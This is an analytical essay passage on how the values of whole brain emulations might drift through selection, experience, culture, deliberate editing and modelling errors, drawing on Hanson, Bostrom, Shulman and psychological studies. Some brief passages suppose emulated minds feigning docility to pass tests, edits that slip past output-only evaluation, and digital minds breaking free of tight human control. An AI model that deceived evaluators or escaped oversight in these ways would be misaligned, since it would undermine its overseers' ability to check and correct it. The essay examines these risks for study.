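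Caplan replies on Econlib that studies of free workers reveal little about workers who cannot quit. He cites the scientists who built Stalin's atomic bomb, who worked quickly and well under threat of death. The example supports his view that fear can motivate complex work, but it weakens the case for selecting docile people. Stalin needed the best physicists available, whatever their temperament. If threats work on brilliant people, an owner has less reason to settle for obedient ones.

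Supervision is also a practical problem. McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, calculates that an owner who checked on an emulation once a day would leave it unsupervised for three or four subjective years at a time, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Someone would have to make decisions between checks, so owners would presumably want loyal managers who could think for themselves rather than wait for orders.

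How much employers would give up by insisting on a trait depends on how rare it is. Before the exchange with Caplan, a commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of a book by Bostrom, dismissed the idea that employers would select people willing to donate everything to the firm. The commenter is evidently Hanson, since another participant calls him Robin. He argued that employers would only need people willing to make copies that earn low wages, and that finding them takes little selection if a large share of humanity is already willing.

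In the earlier illustration, the top 300 people in the world average roughly 5.5 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. If one person in ten accepts the terms, and willingness is unrelated to productivity, the top 300 willing people average about 5.1. If only one in a thousand is docile enough, the average falls to about 4.2. Employers could therefore insist on ordinary willingness and lose little productivity, but insisting on extreme docility would lose them more than one standard deviation. Caplan's outcome requires docility to be worth that loss, which is plausible for routine work that an owner can easily measure but much less plausible for management or research.

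Another participant in the same discussion suggests that egoists who don't identify with their copies would be the easiest people to recruit, since they would ask for few assurances about the copies' treatment. If so, early selection might favor indifference to other emulations more than obedience to employers.

The disagreement affects a large part of Hanson's forecast. Caplan commented on five random pages of *The Age of Em* and judged the book 80% wrong. Hanson put the figure at 63% based on the same comments, and at 31% without Caplan's assumption of robot-like workers.

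### Foxes bred for tameness

Caplan compares emulations to farm animals bred for docility. A Soviet experiment measured how quickly such breeding can work. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Each month, testers offered the pups food by hand and tried to stroke them. The team bred only the tamest, usually no more than 5% of males and 20% of females, and deliberately did not train the foxes.

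Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after Belyaev's death, described the results in 1999. By the sixth generation, some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the testers, and the team created a new "elite" category for them. Elite pups made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. Between the tenth and twentieth generations, the ratio of elite pups to others grew by about 9% per generation, close to the 10% in the worked example.

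The foxes achieved this even though, by Trut's estimate, genes accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how they reacted to people. Copying the single tamest fox, had that been possible, would have been even faster at first, but copying alone would have left every fox exactly as tame as that one. Sexual reproduction kept producing new combinations of genes, and eventually foxes far tamer than any of the founders. Emulations would lack that source of variety, so selection may change them faster at first than it changed the foxes, but less in the long run.

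The foxes also had no job to do, so Belyaev could breed for tameness without worrying about productivity. His testers measured how a fox behaved toward a human hand, which is not quite the same as what the fox cared about. Foxes presumably don't know what a test is for, but an emulation would, and could pretend to be docile to get more copies. Hanson expects emulations to spend time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, which would make pretending risky but wouldn't rule it out.

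The experiment is also famous for apparent side effects, such as floppy ears and patchy coats, which would suggest that selecting for one trait can change others unpredictably. This part of the evidence is weaker than popular accounts suggest, because Kathryn Lord and colleagues later traced the founding foxes to Canadian fur farms, where some of these traits already existed.

### Bostrom's all-work scenario

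Besides obedience, Bostrom worries about what selection would do to people's enjoyment of humor, love, games, art, sport and friendship for their own sake. These inclinations helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, but they might not help an emulation get copied. In the scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the fittest workers spend their lives on nonstop drudgery, perhaps improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They might still be conscious, but much of what makes life worth living would be gone. Bostrom presents this only as a possibility.

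Many apparently useless activities advertise useful qualities. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it, and a good joke may show that the teller is clever. This gives some hope that such activities would survive among emulations, but Bostrom doubts it. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which emulations don't need to reproduce. Emulations could also prove their abilities with less effort by having an auditor inspect them, much as a bank today asks for statements instead of judging customers by their watches. Even if extravagant display survived, it might take the form of waste or aggression instead of music.

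Hanson thinks such scenarios underestimate how useful ordinary human habits are. In *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), he points out that workers who take breaks get more done, and that this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. Letting their minds wander may help workers notice problems they would miss while focused. Workers who build good relationships often do better than those who only complete their immediate tasks, and love and sex help people form relationships. These habits evolved because they made our ancestors more competitive, so he expects an emulation economy to repair and reuse them before discarding them.

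This is a good argument for keeping fun that raises productivity, but it is less reassuring about other kinds. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, the participant who seems to be Hanson argues that poor emulations could still enjoy luxurious surroundings. Another replies that emulations distracted by luxury would lose out to those who ignored it. A coffee break is safe if it adds more to the afternoon's output than is lost during the break, but an evening spent on the violin may not be.

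Bostrom also distinguishes two ways the violinist could lose. She might run out of money and disappear, or she might survive indefinitely while other types outgrow hers. McCluskey's question about whether emulations earn 50% or 1% more than subsistence matters for the first outcome, because a 50% surplus would pay for a lot of time playing the violin. It doesn't prevent the second, because a rival who spends the same surplus on new copies will still gain share every round.

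### Other values that might change

Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* has the most detailed list of possible changes, based mainly on Hanson's book. The list combines the effects of selection with changes that would come from living as an emulation. The table separates the two for some of the main predictions.

| Value or attitude | Predicted change | Reason | Route |
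|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment with a life of little leisure | More | Emulations who accept such lives make more copies | Selection |
| Reluctance to create short-lived copies | Less | Those who refuse lose the work | Selection |
| Cooperation and respect for law | More | They tend to accompany intelligence | Selection, as a by-product |
| Support for war | Less | Most workers would have a subjective age of at least 40 to 50 | Both |
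| Concern for animals | More | Emulations have no need to farm them or test drugs on them | Experience |
| Concern for wild nature | Less | Emulations' survival wouldn't depend on it | Experience |

Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does, and says his own arguments should shift probabilities by "single percentage points at most". Some of the predictions also conflict. Older workers might be less inclined to support war, but Hanson expects poverty to push emulations back toward the values of farming societies, which were more comfortable with war. Religious people seem to be more productive but less innovative, so it's unclear whether employers would prefer them.

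The first two rows are the best supported, because accepting low wages and agreeing to make copies directly affect how many copies an emulation has. The other rows depend on weak correlations among people alive today, which may not hold among the few hundred most productive people.

Hanson argues that emulations who copied themselves simply because they liked having copies around would become more numerous for a while, then fall behind as they ran short of money. He expects selection over many rounds to favor whatever values bring a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, including investments in new copies, skills and leisure.

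## How copies change through experience and culture

Two copies of the same person will become different because they live different lives, even if nobody edits them or chooses between them. This change belongs to the second term of the Price equation, and it supplies the new variety that selection needs to continue.

### One engineer, two histories

Suppose an emulated bridge engineer runs at human speed because she works with human building crews. Her firm wants a new method for designing very long bridges, so she makes a copy, who joins a research group running at 1,000 times human speed. During the ten-day project, the original visits building sites and argues with her husband about moving house, while the copy lives through 27 years.

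At first the copy cares about her husband, her crews and careful work exactly as much as the original does. But the copy then works on simulated bridges, where a bold idea that fails wastes an afternoon. The original has good reason to stay cautious, because she works on building sites where the same failure could kill someone. After decades, the copy may value originality far more than the original does.

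Speed also cuts the copy off from the people she knew. If her husband takes one minute to answer a question, she waits almost 17 hours. She will find her friends and rivals, and perhaps a new husband, within the research group. When the project ends, she may struggle to recall basic details of the argument about the house, which the original still remembers word for word.

Some of these changes affect only skills or beliefs, so the copy might return with new opinions about bridges and the same values. But there is reason to expect her values to change too, because she takes on a whole set of new social roles at once. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, describe a theory in which adults change largely by committing to such roles, for example a job or a family.

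Sending a hundred copies to the research group would not prevent this drift. If they had the same work and friends, they might still agree with one another after 27 years but have all drifted equally far from the engineer who stayed behind. Agreement among copies is therefore poor evidence that their values have stayed the same.

Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, argued by email about who would count as poor in a society of uploads. A million badly paid copies of one person could count as a million poor people or as one rich clan. Hanson leaned toward treating copies separately because they would "diverge quickly enough", though he thought nobody should feel very confident about such questions. James Hughes, a bioethicist, agreed, except for copies networked so tightly with their "parent" that they never develop separate identities. The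 engineer's copy could hardly fit that exception at the speed she runs.

### How stable adult values are

Psychologists often measure the stability of values with a rank-order correlation. It equals 1 if people ranked by how much they care about achievement, for example, are in the same order at the end of a study as at the start, and 0 if the first ranking doesn't help predict the second. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) tracks nine values in 1,599 Dutch people over 12 years. The average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve.

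Together, those numbers suggest more stability than either does alone. If lasting change had brought the correlation down to 0.53 in one year, another eleven years at that rate would have brought it close to zero. Most of the shortfall in the first year must come from imprecise questionnaires and passing moods. Even over six weeks, the average correlation is only 0.75, according to Smallenbroek and Stanciu's review of earlier work. The slow decline after the first year is a better guide to lasting change.

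People's values keep changing in adulthood. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 242 German peace activists and sympathizers from an average age of 28 to 46. Even this group came to care more about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, with the average rising from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. About 45% of the variation in answers came from individuals changing their answers over time. Steady individual trends explained no more than 5.5% of the variation, so most of the change was back and forth.

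The values that matter most to a person seem to last longest. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55 overall but 0.77 at the 80th percentile of importance. For power through wealth, it was 0.92 at the 80th percentile and 0.25 at the 20th. Lake and colleagues suggest that acting on a value strengthens it. If so, the engineer's copy might keep her deepest commitments long after her minor ones had changed. Caring for the people close to you was an exception, with a correlation of about 0.5 however much people valued it.

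Personality traits, which describe how people tend to behave and feel, have a longer research record than values. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people. Between ages 15 and 90, the average levels of the five main traits shifted by 0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a review of 189 samples, found that rank-order stability rises through early life and then hardly increases after 25. These findings give no sign that personality keeps becoming more stable with age, which would have been a reason to expect a 300-year-old emulation to change little.

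The longest study, *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016), followed 174 Scots over 63 years. Teachers rated them at 14 on qualities such as perseverance and self-confidence, and they rated themselves at 77. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated. This probably overstates the change, because teachers judge pupils differently from how pensioners judge themselves, and personality is still developing at 14. The paper also cites a study of Harvard alumni from about age 22 to 67, which found correlations of 0.19 to 0.38 for three traits.

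### Beyond a human lifetime

The Dutch figures allow a rough extrapolation if we assume that measurement error stays constant and that the fall from 0.53 to 0.44 reflects real change. The differences between people's values might all fade at a constant rate, or half of them might be permanent while the rest fade. For each case, the table shows the correlation between people's underlying values at the start and later on.

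| Subjective years | All differences fade | Half are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 27 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Both versions fit the Dutch data equally well. After 45 years, they predict measured correlations of about 0.25 and 0.32, both within the Harvard range for personality. But after a century, the typical gap between a copy's values and her original's would be about 90% of the gap between two strangers in the first version and 70% in the second. After a thousand years, the copy would be no closer to her original than a stranger in the first version, while the gap would still be about 70% in the second. Long-running emulations would therefore drift much further if people have no permanent core of values, but human lives are too short to show whether they have one.

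Correlations also don't measure changes that everyone undergoes together. If the German activists' growing respect for order and tradition continued in a straight line for 1,000 years, it would add 27 points on a nine-point scale. The trend has to flatten or reverse at some point, but nobody has lived long enough for researchers to observe when.

These studies may overstate stability because people drop out of them. Of the 7,453 Australians who answered the first survey on values, fewer than four in ten answered the follow-up two years later, and those who stayed were older and cared less about excitement. People who have just been through a severe upheaval may also be more likely to drop out.

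Human values may be stable partly because of surroundings that emulations would lack. Most adults live in the same country for decades, among people who expect them to behave as they did last year. An emulation could change its city, colleagues and running speed overnight. But its body need not decline with age, and physical decline is a suspected cause of value change in humans.

The human evidence on isolation covers only very short periods. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, studied six men who spent 520 days in a sealed chamber to simulate a trip to Mars. The engineer's copy would live through 520 days in twelve and a half hours. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* reviews earlier research, which found that many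 astronauts talked more about equality and harmony with nature during and after their flights. However, that research relied on memoirs and recollections, and astronauts expect to go home to the people they left.

No human has ever lived among copies of themselves. Identical twins share genes but not memories, and they rarely have more than one identical sibling. A community of copies might reinforce its members' quirks, since none of them would find those quirks odd. Or each copy might work harder to be different, as Hanson expects of emulations with very many siblings. Existing research doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

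### Would a copy stay loyal?

A copy could change a great deal and still wish her original well. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 online essay, looks for a way to build an AI that is smarter than a person and still serves that person's interests. It argues that a sped-up emulation of the same person shows that such an AI is possible in principle.

The essay proposes two hypotheses. "Weak upload sufficiency" holds that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. If such an emulation came to control the world, it would protect its original rather than let anything take her apart for raw materials. "Strong upload sufficiency" holds that near-perfect alignment between an emulation and its original is possible. The emulation could even act purely on the desires its original had before the upload, without giving its own welfare any special weight. Since the strong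 claim is about what is possible, it could be true even if most emulations drift.

The author is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is roughly true of some people. Even so, torture could turn almost any emulation against its original, and running one 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane. The author also expects an emulation made once and then left alone to drift from its original, with strong loyalty eventually decaying into weak loyalty or possibly something worse.

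A commenter under the essay went further, arguing that their own values had changed in ten years, so a much faster copy would diverge quickly. The author replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed, and described feeling protective toward their own younger self. The commenter could still imagine hundreds of years of drift producing a version of themselves that they would find horrifying. The long-term studies support both the author's view that values settle after childhood and the commenter's view that they keep changing.

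But people's affection for their younger selves is weak evidence that a copy would be loyal to a living original, because a younger self can't compete with them for anything. The engineer and her copy could both claim the same savings, house and husband. By then the copy might think of the original much as people think of a cousin they haven't seen since school.

The essay's remedy is for the emulation to keep studying its original. The author presents this as necessary just to understand the original's goals, which a copy could do without sharing them. A copy who no longer cared would have little reason to keep studying. The engineer's copy would also soon run out of new material, because it lives through almost 42 days for every hour of the original's life.

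The remedy of continued study makes sense if the copy is supposed to serve the engineer as she is now. But if it is supposed to serve the desires she had before the upload, studying her as she changes could mislead it, and a saved state from the day of the upload would be a better reference.

### Drift in whole cultures

Emulations would also pick up values from the society around them. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson applies a theory about human culture to both emulations and AI. Neighbors can easily use different songs or tools, so better versions can spread within a society. People who deal with each other every day find it much harder to live by different norms or admire different kinds of success, so norms improve mainly when whole cultures with better ones outgrow the rest.

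Hanson thinks this process has weakened. Compared with a few centuries ago, cultures change faster from within, face less pressure from selection and differ less from one another. He finds it plausible that their norms are drifting away from those that help a society survive and grow. His main example is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation.

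Cultural drift in this sense is narrower than value drift. It covers only changes that arise within a culture without selection guiding them.

Hanson expects digital minds to change faster in every way, so he measures selection and drift relative to that pace. Selection should be much stronger if free copying pushes wages down to subsistence, because poverty, disease or war could then ruin a society with bad norms, as they did in the past. Variety is harder to predict, because cheaper travel and communication, more specialized work and crowding into cities all favor a single world culture, but different groups might handle the transition to digital minds differently. He sees no reason for the natural rate of internal drift to differ much from ours, provided digital minds inherit both our reluctance to change and our admiration for cultural activists.

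A simple model (not Hanson's own) shows why the relative pace matters. Let x be the distance between a society's norm and the version that would help it grow most. In each period, random changes shift x by a typical amount σ, and selection removes a fraction s of the distance. The typical distance eventually settles at

σ / √(2s − s²)

If σ is 1 and s is 1%, the typical distance is about 7. Raising s to 10% reduces it to 2.3. Without selection, the distance keeps growing, in proportion to the square root of the number of periods. With selection, fitting 1,000 times as many periods into a calendar year would make the distance settle sooner, but at the same value.

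For example, suppose one city expects respectable emulations to train for twenty subjective years before taking a job. In a rich society this custom might last indefinitely. At subsistence wages, the city could not cover its hardware costs, and a rival that trained emulations for two years would gradually replace it. One reader asked Hanson whether a virtual world couldn't easily prevent poverty, disease and war. It may well be able to prevent disease, but the rival would still replace the first city, which could not pay for its hardware.

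The correction depends on cultural variety as well as poverty. If every city had the same custom, no rival could outgrow the others by dropping it, and s would be zero however poor everyone was. The assumption of variety is therefore the weakest part of the case that digital minds would escape cultural drift. Hanson also worries that humans who fear misaligned minds might control them too tightly for them to form their own cultures, in which case drift would continue until the minds broke free.

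"Adaptive" here means only that a norm helps the group that holds it survive and grow. The competition that ends wasteful training would also hurt a city that spent 5% of its income on keeping retired emulations running while its rivals deleted theirs. Some decent norms help a group compete, such as honesty in business, which makes trade cheaper. Selection would tend to preserve those norms, but also profitable cruelty, such as the conquest and slavery that often enriched farming empires. A society of emulations could therefore have less cultural drift, in Hanson's sense, than ours and still move further from the values of the people it was copied from.

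## Editing emulated brains, and errors in emulating them

Experience changes an emulation's values, but an owner could also edit the emulation directly and test the edits on copies to find out which are useful. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a way of doing this that could change values without anyone intending it.

### Shulman's improvement loop

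Suppose an insurance company makes a million copies of its emulated claims assessor from the same saved state. It trains some copies by new methods and alters the brain software of others to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. All the copies then assess the same batch of claims. The company uses the best performers as templates for the next generation and deletes the rest, which frees their hardware for another round.

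Because every copy starts out identical, a company that trains or edits copies differently can be fairly sure that a consistent difference in their scores comes from the training or the edit. An employer of ordinary humans cannot give the same person two different educations and compare the results.

Shulman expects most changes to the brain software to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. The loop can still make progress, because the company keeps only the copies that turn out well. But it must be able to delete the failures, since running them all would soon use up its hardware. This is one reason Shulman expects competition to favor superorganisms, whose members accept deletion. Some discoveries would work only on the brain they came from, so a lineage that had experimented on itself for many rounds would have a lead that rivals couldn't easily match.

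### What a test of output misses

The company scores its assessors on speed and accuracy. An edit that helped an assessor concentrate would raise her score, but so might one that stopped her caring about the people whose claims she rejects. The company can't tell from the scores alone which of these happened.

A simple model (not Shulman's) gives an idea of how far this could go. Suppose each edit shifts her concern for claimants by a random amount, typically 0.1 standard deviations as measured among humans. Let ρ be the correlation between an edit's effect on output and its effect on concern. If the company keeps the best copy in each round, then after n rounds her concern will have shifted on average by

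n × ρ × k × 0.1

where k is how far the best copy's output exceeds the average, in standard deviations. For 1,000 copies k is about 3.2, and for a million it is about 4.9. The actual result will also vary randomly around this average, typically by 0.1 × √n.

If ρ is −0.1, meaning that edits that raise output tend very slightly to reduce concern, 100 rounds with 1,000 copies each would lower her concern by about 3.2 standard deviations. If ρ is zero, the average shift is zero, but a typical lineage would still end up about one standard deviation above or below where it began. If each round takes one subjective week, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would finish all 100 rounds in 17 hours.

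Copying alone can't push a population's values beyond those of the most extreme person scanned. Editing removes that limit because every round creates new variation. Values then move at a speed that depends on how much a typical edit affects them. The figure of 0.1 for that effect is only a guess, and if the true figure were 0.01, the shifts would be a tenth as large.

The company could test for values as well as output. Shulman suggests finding copies with trustworthy motives through psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the brain software. Copying makes such tests powerful. If unedited assessors cheat a claimant in 5% of staged cases and edited ones in 7%, the difference might be chance with 1,000 copies of each, but almost certainly isn't with 10,000. In a 2008 online debate with Hanson, Shulman also said that earlier versions of an emulation could examine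 later ones. That would help because the earlier assessor knows what she cared about. But somebody still has to think of the right situation to stage, since a test about claimants won't show that an edited assessor has lost interest in her sister.

Shulman argues that if an edit raises productivity but also the risk of insanity or changed values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt it. For example, suppose emulations earn only 1% more than subsistence. If rivals accept an edit that makes them 5% more productive, and wages per task fall to match, a lineage that refuses the edit can no longer pay for its hardware.

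Some owners would change emulations' values on purpose, and an emulation might do it to its own copies. Shulman imagines an emulation that cares only about its own future selves and is about to split in two. It cares equally about both successors, but each of them would care only about itself. The original therefore has a selfish reason to make them care about each other. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suspects that employers wouldn't need crude methods such as drugs or torture, because ordinary human values are already varied and flexible enough to meet the demand.

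### What drugs and electrodes do to motivation

Medicine offers some evidence on whether small physical changes alter what people want. Doctors treat the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 Parkinson's patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada that looked for binge eating and compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behavior. About 17% of patients taking an agonist had at least one of these problems, compared with 7% of those not taking one.

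Because a survey at one point in time can't show that the drugs were responsible, Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 French patients for up to five years. In their 2018 paper, they estimated that 52% of patients who had ever taken an agonist would develop such a problem within five years, compared with 12% of those who never had. Among 30 affected patients who stopped taking the drugs, the problems gradually cleared up. The disease itself is unlikely to be the cause, because Weintraub's group found in 2013 that 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients reported compulsive symptoms about as often as healthy people.

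Whether a compulsion counts as a changed value depends on the definition. Someone who gambles away their savings and hates doing it has changed values in Hanson's broad sense, but perhaps not in the narrower sense.

Deep brain stimulation is more precise than a drug. Surgeons implant electrodes that send steady electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) assessed 29 Parkinson's patients before surgery and 18 to 24 months after. The patients moved much better, and their scores on cognitive tests hardly changed. But of the 16 who had been working before surgery, only nine went back to work, and 17 of 24 couples had marital conflicts.

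In a German study published in 2015, Lewis and colleagues asked patients and their caregivers whether the patients' personalities had changed. A year after surgery, six of 27 patients reported a change, compared with 10 of 23 caregivers. This gap suggests that asking an edited emulation whether it still feels like the same person could miss changes that others would notice.

Neither study had a control group without surgery, and doctors usually reduce patients' medication after the operation, so the electrodes may not have caused all of these changes. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed what ethicists had written about personality change after stimulation and found that much of it relied on very few firsthand studies.

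The cause is easier to identify when somebody can switch the stimulation off. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man who received electrodes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months later he became devoted to the music of Johnny Cash, which had never meant much to him. Whenever the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favorites. This is a single, harmless case, but it comes close to an edit that changes what a person enjoys for its own sake.

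All these patients had serious illnesses, so the rates may not apply to healthy emulated brains. But their doctors were trying to improve movement or relieve obsessions, and any new tastes and compulsions were accidental. If the insurance company edits emulations to process claims faster, any new tastes or compulsions would similarly be accidental.

### How editable are brains?

Drugs and electrodes show that crude changes to a brain can affect motivation. People disagree about whether repeated crude changes could also keep making an emulation more productive. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson allows only a limited set of tweaks because he thinks brains are too complex and poorly understood for anyone to reorganize them usefully. He still supposes that about 1,000 useful tweaks will be available by the time wages approach subsistence.

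In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson (2016) compares the brain to decades-old financial software. If you had dozens of such programs, all badly tangled, and only as machine code without the readable source code, you could copy and run any of them. But it would be extremely hard to work out a clean, general version, or to change one part without breaking another.

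Smigrodzki replied that brains differ from such software because they are modular and organize themselves by learning, following a fairly small number of principles. As evidence, he cited devices that read signals from a few hundred electrodes and move a limb, bypassing the spinal cord and large parts of the brain. He expected editors to be able to protect an emulation's most important memories and attitudes while clearing out the rest. Hanson answered that one example doesn't show that brains are any more modular than most software, and that programmers also try to clean up old code, with only limited success.

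Other critics of Hanson's view point out that people often recover surprisingly well from brain damage. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children grow up able to walk and hold a conversation. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had had this surgery as children and found that their remaining brain networks were organized much like other people's. These cases are good evidence that a brain can survive large changes, especially early in life, but weaker evidence that random changes will improve one.

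The same critics cite experiments in which electrical stimulation improved people's performance at particular tasks. These would be more direct support, but the results are inconsistent. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies in which healthy people received a single session of weak current through the scalp, and found no reliable effect on thinking. That result doesn't settle the matter either, because access to every cell of an emulated brain would allow much more precise changes than a current through the skull.

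Hanson expects one kind of change, making emulations cheaper to run, to be easy. In his debate with Shulman, he predicted that developers would try many shortcuts in the emulation software, checking that the emulation stayed sane, and would soon cut running costs by several orders of magnitude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, objected that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also make it smarter. Hanson replied that the savings would come from dropping unnecessary detail in the first, overly exact emulations. His reply is reasonable, since developers can find out that a detail doesn't matter without knowing how to build a better mind.

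Even if blind changes to an emulation nearly always do harm, a company that can copy it easily could test many changes on separate copies and keep the few that help. Testing each edited copy might take, say, one subjective month.

| Share of edits that help | Copies tested per useful edit, on average | Total subjective years of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 830 |
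| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 83,000 |

A company with a million emulated workers could meet the requirement in the last row by giving up one month of their work, which would take 44 minutes at 1,000 times human speed.

The search becomes impractical if useful changes only work together. Suppose an improvement requires five separate changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and they help only when all five are made. The company would have to test about 10^15 copies. This makes the argument about modules more important than the argument about damage. A company can improve a modular brain one part at a time, but it may have to change many parts of a tangled brain at once.

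If Hanson is right, editing would add a limited amount of drift and then stop adding more. Suppose each of his 1,000 tweaks moves a given value by 0.05 standard deviations in a random direction. An emulation with all of them would typically end up about 1.6 standard deviations from where it began, and one with only the 50 tweaks most useful for its job would end up about 0.35 from it. Most drift would then have to come from selection and experience.

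If his critics are right, editing could keep changing values for as long as it kept raising output. But an editor who understood brains well enough to isolate a person's attitudes, as Smigrodzki expects, could also leave those attitudes unchanged. So unnoticed drift would probably be fastest when companies could raise output by trial and error but didn't yet know what else they were changing.

That period might be short. Hanson said in the debate that it would take some time to learn to modify human nature substantially. Shulman answered that enormous numbers of fast emulated researchers could experiment on working emulations to find out exactly how minds work. Researchers running at 1,000 times human speed could do 200 years of research in about ten weeks, if they could do all the experiments in software. They would also do all the trial and error in those ten weeks, leaving biological humans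 very little time to object.

### Exact copies and new combinations

Copying errors are much easier to prevent than bad edits. In his 1994 essay, Hanson assumes that a brain model needs about 10^15 bits of fast memory. If a copying process got one bit in a trillion wrong, each copy would contain about 1,000 errors. A computer can detect them by calculating a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit in the file, for both the original and the copy. If the numbers differ, it copies the file again before anyone starts the new mind. Bostrom relies on this kind of check to rule out copying errors. Human children, by contrast, each carry around 60 new genetic mutations.

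A checksum can show that two files match, but not that a deliberate edit will have only the effects its designer intended. Bostrom argues that strengthening a mental or emotional ability, or installing a new one, could have combined effects that nobody can fully predict. For example, an edit that sharpens memory and another that deepens emotional reactions might each be harmless, but an emulation with both might never forgive an insult. With 1,000 possible tweaks there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so a company that has tested every tweak separately has left nearly all the combinations it might sell untested.

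Bostrom also imagines that, as neuroscience advances, companies learn to isolate modules that handle particular mental tasks and connect them to modules from other people's uploads. The modules may need training before they can communicate, and those that follow a common standard are worth more because they work with more of the others. An upload might rent an arithmetic module instead of doing its own arithmetic, then hire a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it might hire an "executive-module" that reads its goals and makes its personal decisions.

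The arithmetic module probably poses little risk to anyone's values. The executive module is more worrying, because people's goals are often vague or contradictory, and whoever built the module decides how it resolves them. An upload that wants both a successful career and time with its friends might find that its module always prioritizes the career. If employers then preferred to hire uploads with that module, its way of settling conflicts could spread through many lineages that started with different values.

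Mixing modules would also give emulations a steady supply of new combinations, which Belyaev's foxes had and exact copies lack. If 100 people each contributed five modules, and every set of five worked together, there would be 100^5, or ten billion, possible minds.

However, most of those sets might not work. Bostrom accepts that a mathematical module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module. Standardization could then fail, and the most efficient unit might remain about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to be confident of this, since the human arrangement may be best only for brains made of living cells.

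### When the emulation is inaccurate

An emulation's values can also differ from the original person's because the emulation is inaccurate. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, researchers partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about the processes that take more than about five seconds, which thinking depends on. These processes include lasting changes in connections and in which genes a cell uses. A model without them would resemble the emulated fly, whose connections never change with use.

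Few employers would want a worker who can't learn, so builders who didn't understand the slow processes might fill the gap with machine learning. They would adjust an artificial learning rule until the model matched recordings of real brains or the person's known behavior. But very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior for a while. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls part of a crustacean's stomach. They found that versions with widely different cells and connections could produce almost identical rhythms. Marder's laboratory later heated real circuits of this kind from crabs. The circuits had similar rhythms at ordinary temperatures but broke down in different ways when overheated.

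An emulation with trained substitutes might likewise match the assessor for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge. The slow processes are the hardest part of the brain's workings to copy, and they matter most for value drift because they also govern how experience changes a person.

Small errors matter most if they always push in the same direction. Suppose the artificial learning rule leaves the assessor 0.001 standard deviations more ambitious each subjective day than her own brain would have. After a 30-day trial, the error is only 0.03 standard deviations, which nobody would notice. After ten subjective years, which take less than four days at 1,000 times human speed, it is 3.65. If the daily errors went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical total after ten years would be 0.06.

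Builders have a reason to introduce this kind of consistent error. A model's job performance is easier to measure than whether it learns the way a particular person did. If builders adjust the learning rule to improve job performance, the rule's errors will tend to favor whatever helps at work.

They would also struggle to detect the error. The scan would probably have destroyed the assessor's brain, so they couldn't compare the emulation with the person she would have become. They could track whether the average values of a group of emulations diverged from those of a group of similar humans. But humans can't be sped up, so checking ten years of drift would take ten calendar years. In that time, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 10,000 years.

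In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, the organizer notes that an inaccurate emulation might be humanlike without being a copy of a specific person. It might even be humanlike only in the tasks it can do, and alien in other respects. Hanson expected in 1994 that models which got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would mostly go crazy or attempt suicide. Builders would notice those failures and try to fix them, but they would have much less reason to fix an error that left an emulated worker calm and productive but indifferent to her family.

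Shulman (2012) suggests in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that the first productive emulations might resemble amnesiacs with brain damage, whom developers had gradually altered to perform better. A company or government that waited for faithful copies of stable, decent people would risk losing an enormous advantage to one that didn't. The values of the altered emulations could change most before they started work.

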